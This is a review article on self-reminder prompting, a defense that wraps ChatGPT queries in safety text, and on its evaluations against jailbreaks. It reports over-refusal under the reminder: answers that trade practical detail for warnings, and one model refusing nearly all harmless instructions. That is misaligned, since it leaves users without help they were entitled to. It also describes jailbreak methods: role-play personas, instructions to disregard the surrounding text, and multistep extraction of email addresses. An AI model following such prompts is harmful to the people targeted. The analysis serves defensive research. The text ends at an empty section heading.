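# Self-reminder prompting as a defense of ChatGPT against jailbreak attacks

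## How the self-reminder works

Self-reminder prompting defends a chatbot by placing a short instruction to answer responsibly before and after each user message, to make it harder for users to bypass the model's safety training. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* and reported that it cut the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that succeed, from 67.21% to 19.34% on ChatGPT.

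A language model that has only learned to predict internet text will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The wording of an input can still overcome this learned tendency to refuse. A jailbreak attack is an input written to make a safety-trained model produce content it would normally refuse. It usually combines a jailbreak prompt, which is a reusable passage meant to make the model ignore its rules, with a malicious instruction, which is the specific harmful request.

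One jailbreak prompt works with many different requests, so people could share it, and by early 2023 they did so openly. Jailbreak Chat, a public website, listed 76 of them when Xie and colleagues drew on it. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that circulated online from December 2022 onward, found that they averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. They grew longer over the months, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released versions with stronger safeguards. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that moving from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4 lowered the success rate substantially, but the average stayed high even on GPT-4. Several groups were by then sorting and measuring jailbreak prompts, but Xie and colleagues wrote that work on how to stop them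 was still missing.

The self-reminder paper has eight authors, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the University of Science and Technology of China, Tsinghua University, Sony AI and Microsoft Research Asia. *Nature Machine Intelligence* received it on 19 May 2023 and published it online on 12 December. In the main experiments, "ChatGPT" means the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the authors queried through Microsoft's Azure service.

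### The wrapper

The self-reminder adds 39 words to the user's message, some before it and the rest after. The part before opens with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading ..." and then asks the model to answer the query responsibly. The part after repeats that opening sentence with the word "Remember" in front of it. If *p* is the part before, *q* the user's message and *s* the part after, a defended model receives *p* + *q* + *s*, joined in that order, instead of *q* alone.

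Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a blackmail letter to a single mother whose child the sender has kidnapped. ChatGPT refused the bare request, citing its ethical standards, but wrote the letter when they put the same request inside a public jailbreak prompt. It refused again when they placed the two halves of the reminder around the unchanged jailbreak message. The reminder doesn't detect or remove the attack, so the model still processes the entire jailbreak prompt. The same 39 words are also added around harmless questions, such as a request for a pasta recipe.

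A self-reminder changes only the text the model receives, so it needs no training and no access to the weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). RLHF and other fine-tuning change those numbers, which requires the model itself, suitable data and a good deal of computing. A company that uses ChatGPT through a programming interface can't change the weights, but it controls the software that passes along a customer's message and can easily add the reminder text before and after it. Because the reminder doesn't train the model, it depends on earlier training having taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues found it much less effective on Vicuna, an open model whose makers had not emphasized that kind of training.

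The self-reminder is a prompt-level defense, which means it changes only the text that a model receives. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists it under "prompt optimization", next to methods that refine protective text automatically. The label is slightly odd because people wrote the self-reminder's three sentences by hand, although the 2023 paper also contains an automatic version.

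Where exactly the halves go has turned out to be less settled than it looks. Xie and colleagues call the wrapper a system prompt, a term that normally means instructions from the operator of a chatbot rather than from its user. Many chat interfaces have one slot for such instructions, ahead of the conversation, and a text that belongs on both sides of a message does not fit into it. Later researchers have dealt with this in different ways:

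- In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), both halves surround the user's instruction, and "assistant" replaces "ChatGPT".
- Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, moved the opening half into the system prompt and left the closing half behind the instruction in the user's turn. Their version has "AI" for "ChatGPT".
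- The experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) put a randomly chosen adaptation of the text in front of each input.
- *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) keeps the original wording and wraps the whole query. It keeps the name too, so diffusion language models, which are a different kind of system from ChatGPT, received an instruction to be a responsible ChatGPT.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) departs furthest from the original meaning of "Self-Reminder". It uses the term for a safety instruction in the system prompt combined with feedback that the model writes about its previous answer and carries into later prompts. The safety instruction is identical to the one in the paper's other baseline, a plain "Defense Prompt". Because papers use the label for different methods, their "Self-Reminder" scores may not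 be comparable.

The self-reminder's placement probably affects how well it works. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested a different safety prompt, placed in the system prompt, which defended well when it was close to the attack. Its protection weakened as the researchers inserted more text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, between the two. With enough of this padding, the model did worse than it did with the same padding and no safety prompt. If the opening half of a self-reminder is in the system prompt, it may end up just as far from the latest message in a long chat. The original self-reminder wraps each query, and its closing half always comes directly after the attack, so distance should weaken it less, though the experiment did not include it.

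### The authors' reasons

The name comes from psychology. People use self-reminders, whether mental notes or outward cues, to remember a task or keep to a way of behaving, and Xie and colleagues cite research on self-regulation going back to the 1970s. Because language models show some human-like patterns of reasoning, a technique that helps people behave as they intend might also help a model. The comparison is loose because people usually create their own reminders, whereas the operator supplies ChatGPT's and attaches it to every message.

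The authors also cite studies in which language models checked or corrected their own answers, but they acknowledge that those studies involved benign users, while a jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the model's ethics. They do not discuss another difference, which is that the hand-written reminder contains no request to check the answer. The model produces its answer in one pass and never has a draft to correct.

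The paper's remaining argument is based on how jailbreaks work. Many jailbreak prompts, including 57 of the 58 in the paper's test set, give the model a role to which the usual rules do not apply. The paper treats such a role as a "mode". If a user's text can put ChatGPT into a lawless mode, an operator's text might put it into a responsible one, and the user's text should have less influence when the operator's text surrounds it. The paper also infers that ChatGPT is "aware" of its mode, but the argument only requires that developers train models to follow instructions. The self-reminder uses for defense the same instruction-following ability that jailbreak prompts exploit.

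Separate research also supports the claim that the operator's text affects whether jailbreaks succeed. *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested the same jailbreak prompts on models with long, short or no system messages, and found that success rates differed markedly on every model except Vicuna. The self-reminder also had the least effect on Vicuna, which suggests that Vicuna is not very responsive to this kind of text.

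It is harder to tell how completely the outer mode displaces the inner one. *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"*, by Xie, Yi and colleagues, includes a case in which ChatGPT, with the reminder in place, refused the harmful request but used the answer format that the jailbreak prompt had laid down. This doesn't fit a simple version of the idea, because some of the attacker's role survived. It is a single example, though, and in the document's other cases the jailbreak's format disappears altogether.

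### Does the psychology explain the effect?

The self-reminder could work by reminding ChatGPT of its values, but the 2023 experiments do not show this. They compare ChatGPT with and without a reminder, and the main paper reports no control with neutral text of equal length in the same positions, such as three sentences about the weather. Some of the drop in attack success rate might therefore come from having any extra text between the attack and the answer, which could weaken the jailbreak prompt's influence on how the reply begins. Even if the reminder's content causes the entire drop, "the model follows a plain instruction" explains the result as well as "the model remembers its values" does.

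The self-reminder's weak effect on Vicuna does not show which of these explanations is right either. Xie and colleagues take it as a sign that a model must have values before it can be reminded of them, but a model with little training in refusal would presumably also respond weakly to a simple order to refuse.

A later experiment comes closer to the missing control. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, collected jailbreak attacks that had already succeeded against eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and then tried several reminders on them:

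| Text added to the attack | Jailbreak ASR, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| None | 95.97% |
| Reminder to be helpful | 68.22% |
| Self-Reminder | 41.03% |

A text that only encouraged helpfulness lowered the jailbreak success rate by about 28 percentage points, though one might expect it to raise the rate. The self-reminder lowered it by about 55, so roughly half of the benefit was available without any appeal to responsibility. This is evidence against the view that the method works purely by appealing to the model's values. The evidence is not conclusive, because encouragement to be helpful is hardly neutral text, and it appeared only after the request, while the self-reminder appears both before and after. Still, the most natural reading is that some of the protection comes from having more operator text close to the answer, and the rest from what that text asks for.

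### Prefix, suffix and tone

Xie and colleagues also varied the reminder, again on GPT-3.5-Turbo with ten malicious instructions. In one test, they used only the opening half or only the closing half. The opening half protected better than the closing half, but neither did as well as the full wrapper. They conclude that enclosing the query is important because it establishes a context for everything inside. They speculate that the opening half works better because many training prompts state the model's role at the beginning, so a role stated there has more influence.

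Both ideas are reasonable, but the variants also differ in length, which makes them hard to compare. If each variant kept its half as the paper prints it, the full wrapper had 39 words, the opening half 24 and the closing half 15, and protection increased with length. The opening half also directly asks for a responsible answer to the query, which the closing half does not. A fairer test would swap the texts between the two positions. The result supports using both halves, or the opening half if only one will fit, but it is weaker evidence about why this works better.

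Tone made less difference. The researchers also wrote a version of the reminder that warns the model and one that praises it. All three versions defended ChatGPT, and praise did slightly better than the others, which the researchers connect to classroom research on the effects of praise. A slight advantage on one version of one model is weak evidence about how models respond to kindness, but operators can conclude that the reminder does not depend on one particular tone.

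### Letting models write the reminder

The hand-written reminder was a proof of concept, which the researchers then used language models to improve. They described jailbreak attacks and psychological self-reminders to ChatGPT in its web interface and asked for five pairs of texts, with one text in each pair to go before the user's message and the other after it. The pair that the paper prints in full has the model consider the consequences of its response before answering, then reflect on whether the response encourages harm. This is closer to self-correction than anything in the hand-written version. The five pairs and the hand-written reminder gave the researchers six starting points.

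To improve them, the authors needed attacks to practice on that would not turn up again in the final test. They combined 37 additional jailbreak prompts with 10 additional malicious instructions, which gave 370 training attacks. One round of the procedure then goes as follows:

1. The model answers the training attacks with the current reminder around them. Two automatic checks judge whether each attack succeeded, and the procedure uses the cases on which they agree to work out the training ASR.
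2. GPT-4 receives five of the attacks that got through, together with the reminder that failed to stop them, and gives five reasons for the failure.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the reminder in the light of those reasons, and the new text goes into the next round.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds from each starting point and stops early if the training ASR drops below 5%. The researchers kept the text with the lowest ASR. They compare the record of failed and successful attacks to a loss function, the quantity that ordinary training tries to reduce, although each step here changes a few words of English instead of the model's weights. With six starting points, ten rounds and 370 attacks, the procedure can take up to 22,200 queries, not counting the automatic checks and GPT-4's own work. It is not entirely automatic, since the request for reasons includes hints from the researchers' study of jailbreaks.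 The hints are that the boundary between reminder and user text may be unclear, that the reminder may lack features of the user's prompt, and that its tone may need changing.

The optimized text has the same structure as the hand-written reminder and is eight words longer. Its opening half mentions ethical guidelines and prohibits offensive content as well as harmful and misleading content. The bigger change is in the closing half, after the query. The hand-written reminder asks for a responsible answer and never mentions refusal, while the optimized version includes an explicit order to "refuse any requests that involve harmful or misleading content".

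The versions written by ChatGPT, Xie and colleagues, and the optimization loop all lowered the ASR on the separate test attacks. Xie and colleagues highlight the size of the drop for the optimized version, but they did not test its edits one at a time. The order to refuse seems the most likely cause of the improvement, though the new wording of the first half may also have contributed.

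## The 2023 dataset and results

Xie and colleagues measured the drop in attack success rate from 67.21% to 19.34% on 580 attacks, which pair each of 58 jailbreak prompts with each of ten malicious instructions. This is a static test, because the people who wrote the prompts knew nothing about the defense. The paper also reports smaller, separate experiments with adapted attacks and with attempts to extract private data.

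### Building the attacks

The prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a site that Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, started in early 2023. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported that Albert collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could submit more and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. The site therefore listed prompts that hobbyists had found and liked, not a random sample of all the prompts that might work on ChatGPT.

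Xie and colleagues started with the 76 prompts on the site and left out two that needed manual work for each new task. They tried the other 74 on undefended ChatGPT and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time. The filter makes sense, since testing a defense requires prompts that work without it, but it also raises the baseline. The published undefended ASR of 67.21% covers only the 58 prompts they kept. If the 16 discarded prompts succeeded between 0% and 20% of the time, the ASR for all 74 would have been between 53% and 57%.

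The researchers screened the prompts only on ChatGPT, so some may never have worked on the other models in the study. This selection may explain some of the gap between ChatGPT's baseline and theirs.

Five of the ten instructions ask for misinformation, and the other five are "toxic", which here means that the output would directly serve a harmful or prohibited purpose. Xie and colleagues list the topics in the supplement to the paper's preprint. The misinformation includes the benefits of eating glass, a denial of global warming and a claim that a large bank will soon fail. The toxic group includes a phishing email, a blackmail letter and an advertisement for illegal drugs.

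The main article does not report how often these ten instructions succeed without a jailbreak prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why such rates matter. In another jailbreak study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, and many of those requests were innocuous. Xie and colleagues' instructions are more clearly objectionable, but ChatGPT might have written some of the misinformation without a jailbreak prompt, and in those cases the prompt contributed little to the attack's success.

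Longer jailbreak prompts generally had higher success rates. So did prompts that gave the model a persona exempt from the usual rules, the 16 that added a fictional scenario, and the 28 that told the model to leave out ethical disclaimers. A warning tone, which 26 prompts used, made little or no difference.

These are correlations within a small, preselected group. Only one of the 58 prompts had no persona, so the comparison for personas depends on that single prompt. Longer prompts also have more room for the other features, so it is hard to say whether length itself helps. The filter does not explain why personas are so common, since *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* examined 78 prompts from the same website and classed 97.44% of them as some form of pretending.

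Xie and colleagues expected the dataset to need regular updates as models changed. Other researchers have reused it, sometimes in a different form. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) describes its "Self Reminder Data" as 155 jailbreak prompts, although the 2023 test and training sets together contain 95. Its test combines 75 of those 155 prompts with five harmful requests from a different collection. Success rates on "Self Reminder Data" may therefore not be comparable with the original 67.21% or 19.34%.

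### Scoring the answers

Four models, 580 attacks and five runs with and without the reminder produce 23,200 answers. People can read that many, and the researchers behind *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* scored 31,200 by hand, but Xie and colleagues automated most of the work with two checks:

- They added a request for a marker string to each malicious instruction. A model that complied would normally print the marker, and a model that refused would leave it out.
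- They asked ChatGPT to classify each answer according to whether it contained unethical content or the specific thing requested, such as a phishing email.

If the two checks agreed, the authors accepted the verdict. If they disagreed, a person decided. The preprint's supplement compares the checks with human labels on 200 ChatGPT answers without the reminder and 200 with it:

| | Without reminder | With reminder |
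|---|---|---|
| Marker check correct | 91.50% | 96.50% |
| GPT classifier correct | 95.00% | 92.00% |
| The two checks agreed | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Correct when they agreed | 98.32% | 98.89% |

These percentages correspond to three wrong verdicts among 179 agreements without the reminder, and two among 181 with it. So few errors can't account for a drop of 48 percentage points.

The marker slightly affected the result, because asking for it changes the attack. On a sample of attacks without the marker, the reminder lowered the ASR from 65.74% to 22.04%. With the marker, it lowered the ASR from 68.89% to 19.63%, so the marker made the reminder look about five and a half percentage points more effective. The paper describes this impact as insignificant, and it doesn't threaten the paper's conclusion.

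The supplement gives accuracy figures for ChatGPT alone, which matters when comparing models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other.

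Low success rates are especially sensitive to false positives, which are failed attacks that a judge counts as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels, and the best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures in one dataset. A judge with that error rate would report an ASR of nearly 6% even if every attack failed. GPT-4 and Llama-2 both scored below 5% with the reminder, so a few scoring mistakes could change their results noticeably, while ChatGPT's 19.34% would be less affected.

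A "success" also didn't have to be useful to the attacker. The classifier checked whether harmful content was present, and the marker could appear above a very poor answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing evaluation methods overstated jailbreak effectiveness compared with human judgment, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. Some of the successes in the 2023 data, both with and without the reminder, were probably of little use to the attacker. That would affect the two success rates more than the proportion of attacks that the reminder stopped.

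### Results on four models

The reminder lowered the average ASR on every model. Each cell in the table shows the ASR without the reminder, then the ASR with it. The two right-hand columns average the paper's results for the five instructions of each type.

| Model | All attacks | Misinformation | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% → 19.34% | 80.3% → 24.5% | 54.1% → 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% → 4.65% | 37.9% → 9.3% | 2.1% → 0.0% |
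| Llama-2 | 14.17% → 4.97% | 22.0% → 8.1% | 6.3% → 1.9% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% → 69.62% | 87.9% → 73.0% | 85.4% → 66.3% |

In an average run, about 390 of the 580 attacks on ChatGPT succeeded without the reminder and about 112 succeeded with it, a reduction of roughly 71%. The reduction was 77% for GPT-4, 65% for Llama-2 and 20% for Vicuna. GPT-4 without a reminder did about as well as ChatGPT with one, so a customer could have gained as much against these attacks by switching to GPT-4, though the ChatGPT-only filter favors GPT-4 in this comparison.

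The ASR is an average over single attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a "one-shot" rate, which counts single attempts, from a "Top-1" rate, which counts a goal as met if any of several attempts works. The 2023 figures are one-shot rates. Even on the instruction where the reminder protected ChatGPT best, the ASR was 8.28%, or four to five of the 58 prompts in each run. An attacker who tried all 58 would therefore have got every one of the ten harmful outputs from ChatGPT with the reminder in place. GPT-4 with the reminder, however, gave none of the five toxic outputs in any of the five runs.

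Some jailbreak prompts got past the self-reminder more often than others. Xie and colleagues found that the hardest to stop had very detailed instructions aimed at a specific goal, or forbade the kind of caveat that a defended model tends to give.

Misinformation got through more often than toxic content on all four models. The authors suggest that developers had concentrated on overtly harmful requests during training, and that words such as "blackmail" make those requests easier to recognize. Both explanations fit the results without the reminder, where most of the gap already existed. They don't imply that the reminder works better against toxic requests, and for ChatGPT the difference was small. The reminder prevented about 74% of the successful attacks seeking toxic content and 70% of those seeking misinformation.

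Vicuna gained the least, which fits its limited safety training. The Vicuna Team (2023) made the first version by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The test used a later version, 1.3. The team wrote that they had not sufficiently optimized Vicuna for safety, and they relied on a separate OpenAI filter to screen what people typed into the public demo. Vicuna may still have learned some refusals from ChatGPT's replies in the training conversations.

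Vicuna's baseline results also support this. The other three models resisted toxic requests much better than requests for misinformation, while Vicuna complied with both at nearly the same rate. It seems to have distinguished little between more and less harmful requests.

### How precise are the figures?

Xie and colleagues report a standard deviation with each average, ±1.28 points for undefended ChatGPT and ±0.37 with the reminder. The P value for ChatGPT, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reminder had no effect, is 3.26 × 10⁻¹³. These figures account only for variation between five runs of the same 580 attacks. A t-test using the paper's averages and standard deviations, with five runs per condition, gives almost exactly the published P value.

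Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty in a test score that comes from randomness in the model's answers to a given question from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the test reduces only the randomness in the answers, so running these 58 prompts five or more times can establish how ChatGPT handles them, but not how it would handle other prompts.

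The 580 attacks aren't independent, because each of the 58 prompts appears in ten of them. Even if they were, the standard error of the 19.34% figure would be roughly 1.6 points, four times the published standard deviation. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can make a standard error three times too small. In the extreme case, where each prompt works with all ten instructions or with none, the test has only 58 independent observations. The standard error is then about 5.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Using only ten instructions adds further uncertainty.

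None of this puts the effect in doubt, since even 30% is far below 67%, but the second decimal place in 19.34% means very little. The calculation also assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones, so the error bar doesn't account for new kinds of attack.

### Effects on harmless requests

Xie and colleagues ran ChatGPT on 12 standard language benchmarks with and without the reminder to see whether it worsens ordinary answers. Eight of the benchmarks test language understanding, and the other four test summarization, translation and question answering. Nine of the 12 scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

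The largest gain was on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the score rose from 79.88 to 82.64. The largest loss was on MNLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy there fell from 72.90% to 69.03%.

The authors attribute these results to the reminder making ChatGPT reason more before it answers. This could help with yes-or-no questions but push the model toward the cautious "neutral" option in MNLI. They saw the extra reasoning when they removed the restrictions on answer format. For example, ChatGPT with the reminder classified the sentiment of the phrase "a better movie" as "positive" and added a paragraph of justification. In the scored tests, however, the prompts in the preprint's supplement told the model to reply directly with a letter, which left no room for written reasoning. A general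 shift toward caution could still explain the MNLI result, but the article gives only overall accuracy, not the count of "neutral" answers that would help test this.

Benchmarks like these can't reveal over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Grammar questions and news articles for translation don't look like requests for help with a crime, so even an overcautious model has no reason to refuse them. A test for over-refusal needs innocent questions on sensitive subjects. The preprint's supplement has three, about buying a gun in California, buying marijuana there and finding a surrogate mother. ChatGPT with the reminder answered all three, and the authors conclude that the reminder did not stop it from handling borderline questions. Three examples are too few to give a refusal rate, though, and researchers published measured rates for the method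 only later, including in 2026.

The reminder made ChatGPT's answers more cautious. Without it, the answer to the gun question began with the safety certificate, the licensed dealer and the background check. With it, ChatGPT first said that it must promote responsible and ethical behavior, and later warned about legal consequences and accidents. The paper acknowledges that these statements add words without information and could make the chatbot worse to use, and that standard tasks can't measure the effect on every kind of query.

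All three answers were shorter with the reminder, though the gun answer only slightly, at about 190 words compared with 200. Warnings replaced practical detail. With the reminder, the gun answer left out the minimum ages and the need for identification and proof of residency. The surrogacy answer dropped the suggestions to use matching websites and ask for referrals, and mostly told the user to consult a professional. A test that counted only refusals would score all of these answers as fully helpful.

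## Adaptive attacks and later models

The main 2023 test was static, meaning it measured how many of a fixed set of existing attacks the defense stopped. Someone attacking a real chatbot can change a message that fails and try again. Attacks designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defense are called adaptive. A static test leaves them out and doesn't measure how hard it would be to find an attack that gets through, so it can make a defense look stronger than it is.

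The self-reminder is especially vulnerable because it and the attack both reach the model as text, and the answer depends on how much influence each has. Training can give some instructions more influence than others, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow the reminder when the two conflict. Unlike the reminder, a separate filter lets the operator's software block the answer to any message it flags, regardless of what the model would have written, though filters also make mistakes. The reminder's wording has been public since 2023, so attackers can design their messages around it. An operator could use a private version, but attackers would still see which of their messages worked.

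### The authors' adaptive test

Xie and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote two adaptive attacks by hand. Both surround a jailbreak with text that tells ChatGPT to disregard the instructions outside it. The researchers used the same version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the same number of malicious instructions as in their main test, and found the reminder "generally robust". They attribute this to the reminder's position outside the user's text. The article shows the results as a box plot and gives no average ASR to compare with the 19.34% from the static test.

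The two attacks asked for much the same thing but had different success rates. Xie and colleagues call this difference intriguing and leave it for future research, but it weakens their conclusion. If wording affects success, attackers have a reason to try many wordings, and the test included only two. If half of all possible wordings would defeat the reminder, two picked at random would both fail one time in four, while 20 would all fail only about once in a million.

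The attacks were also adaptive only in their design, because the researchers ran them as fixed text and did not revise them in response to ChatGPT's answers. An outsider would have had more reason to keep trying until something worked. The test does show that a simple order to ignore the surrounding text was not enough to undo the defense on that model, which is useful to know because many attackers would probably try that early on.

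### Attacks on private data

A separate experiment in the 2023 paper, with a less reassuring result, tested whether the reminder could stop ChatGPT from revealing people's email addresses. Xie and colleagues sampled 200 addresses from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron: 100 "frequent" ones, which end in the company's own domain, and 100 "infrequent" ones, which do not. They used three kinds of attack from an earlier study: a direct request, a single-step jailbreak and a multistep jailbreak.

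The researchers counted an attack as successful if ChatGPT gave any address, and recorded separately whether the address was correct. Each cell shows the rate without the reminder, then the rate with it.

| Attack | Frequent: any address (ASR) | Frequent: correct address | Infrequent: any address (ASR) | Infrequent: correct address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.40% → 0.20% | 0.20% → 0.20% | 0.60% → 0.20% | 0.40% → 0.00% |
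| Single-step jailbreak | 62.60% → 21.00% | 37.00% → 9.60% | 49.40% → 11.60% | 8.60% → 2.00% |
| Multistep jailbreak | 93.20% → 80.00% | 56.00% → 46.40% | 88.60% → 78.60% | 16.00% → 14.60% |

For frequent addresses, the reminder stopped about two-thirds of the single-step attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about one-seventh of the multistep ones. Even with the reminder, the multistep attack obtained the correct address for 46 of the 100 frequent entries on average. For infrequent entries, most of the addresses ChatGPT gave were wrong, so the attack success rate overstates the loss of privacy.

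The paper suggests that the multistep attack weakens the reminder by including text that makes ChatGPT appear to have already accepted the jailbreak. This is plausible, but the multistep attack was also stronger even without the reminder, and an attack that works 93% of the time can lose some of its force and still usually succeed. The reminder's effects on the two attacks differ less when measured in odds (successes divided by failures) than in success rates, but they still differ. On frequent addresses, the reminder reduced the odds of success by a factor of about six for the single-step attack and about three and a half for the multistep one.

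This was a static test because the earlier study's attacks were not aimed at the reminder. One of them still largely got past it, so the claim of "generally robust" is hard to extend beyond the two attacks the authors wrote themselves.

### Evidence from stronger attacks

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) found that the reminder cut the attack success rate on a later version of GPT-3.5 from 51.3% to 35.9% for handwritten jailbreak prompts, but only from 72.8% to 67.2% and from 81.0% to 75.4% for two automated attacks. An attack counted as successful on a question if any of up to 24 or 25 attempts worked, so these rates are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in the 2023 paper. The three attacks can still be compared with each other, because they had about the same number of attempts.

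*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defenses, not including the self-reminder. Adaptive attacks broke three related prompt-level defenses, with success rates above 95%. One of the three, Prompt Sandwiching, resembles the self-reminder in placing trusted text after the untrusted text. Static attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and a similar defense had success rates as low as 1%, so the static results were almost useless for predicting how those defenses would perform against a determined attacker.

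Prompt Sandwiching isn't exactly comparable to the self-reminder, because it is mainly a defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The third defense, robust prompt optimization (RPO), does target jailbreaks, and it did no better. It would be surprising if the self-reminder's 39 fixed words withstood attacks that defeated an automatically optimized text, but nobody in these studies tested the self-reminder against comparably strong attacks.

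### Two versions of the reminder on Qwen2.5

Researchers were still using the self-reminder as a point of comparison in 2026, on newer models than those in the original paper, though not the strongest of that year. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both the handwritten reminder and the optimized one on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024. They used nine sets of attacks and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the average and five of the nine sets.

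| Attacks | No defense | Handwritten reminder | Optimized reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine sets | 23.7% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| Prompts from an automated random search | 83.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Prompts that another model refined (PAIR) | 45.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| Code-based prompts | 15.2% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts | 42.8% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| Jailbreak Chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

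Both reminders cut the average by more than half, and the optimized version still did better than the other on a model very different from the one its authors had tuned it for. The average gives every set equal weight, but one set, the 100 random-search prompts, accounts for 56% of the improvement from either reminder.

The Jailbreak Chat prompts come from the same website as the 2023 dataset, and none of them worked on Qwen2.5-72B even without a defense. Takemoto had already measured a similar decline during 2023, when the ASR of handwritten prompts on GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2% on the March version to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. Better training was now blocking some of the attacks that the reminder was meant to block. But Llama-3.1-70B without a defense still gave harmful answers to 26% of the Jailbreak Chat prompts.

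The DAN result is stronger evidence against the self-reminder, because DAN prompts are handwritten role-play prompts, the type it was meant to stop. The handwritten reminder prevented only about 7% of the attacks that succeeded without it, compared with 71% in the original test on ChatGPT. Developers may have trained their models against the easier prompts, leaving those that are also harder for a reminder to stop.

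The questions inside the prompts may also affect the results. The DAN set has 390 prompts from the collection behind the *Do Anything Now* study, and Takemoto used 390 questions from that study. GPT-3.5 answered about a third of those questions without any jailbreak when given up to 25 tries, including most of the requests for legal opinions. If the DAN prompts contain the same questions, some answers counted as successes may be ones that a responsible model has little reason to withhold.

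Qwen2.5-72B rarely refused harmless requests with either reminder. Averaged over two benchmarks, it refused 2.8% of them with the handwritten reminder and 1.1% with the optimized one, compared with 0.1% without either. All of the added refusals were on ordinary instructions. With either reminder, the model refused none of the 775 harmless requests that were meant to look suspicious, though one would expect it to refuse those more often.

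The comparison used stored prompts, even for attacks that normally adjust to their target. Yin and colleagues ran live, adaptive attacks only on DoubtProbe, their own defense. The three adaptive attackers reached ASRs of 4%, 10% and 22%, compared with an average of 3.3% for the stored prompts. There are no matching figures for the reminder, so its 11.4% and 9.7% are best read as results against stored prompts only.

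### A robot that looks after patients

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm, and replied with commands for the robot. A GPT-5.4 judge recorded a violation if the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The researchers then added the reminder to the 17 models with violation rates above 80%.

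The average violation rate of these models fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. It fell in 15 of the 17 models, by at most 13 percentage points, and no model ended up below 71.9%. The test was static and used plain requests without jailbreak prompts, so it measures whether the reminder makes a model refuse harmful requests more often in general, not whether it stops jailbreaks.

Nakao and Takemoto attribute the small effect to weak safety training, and Xie and colleagues explained Vicuna's result the same way. Choosing the 17 worst models also made a poor result more likely and left out the safest ones, including every Claude model.

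Weak training may not fully explain these results, though. One of the 17 models was a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to the model on which the reminder had originally worked so well. Its violation rate was 93.3% without the reminder. The three largest reductions, of 11.5 points or more, were in other models, so its rate with the reminder must still have been above 80%. The kind of task may partly explain this, since the reminder warns against harmful "content", while a robot controller writes commands. The researchers cite earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they must answer in a structured format.

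The reminder had no consistent effect on over-refusal, which rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The changes were mostly modest, except in MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, which went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. Even then, its violation rate on the harmful instructions was at least 71.9%. An operator could not have predicted this from the group's average, so the reminder needs testing on the particular model that will use it.

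### Diffusion language models

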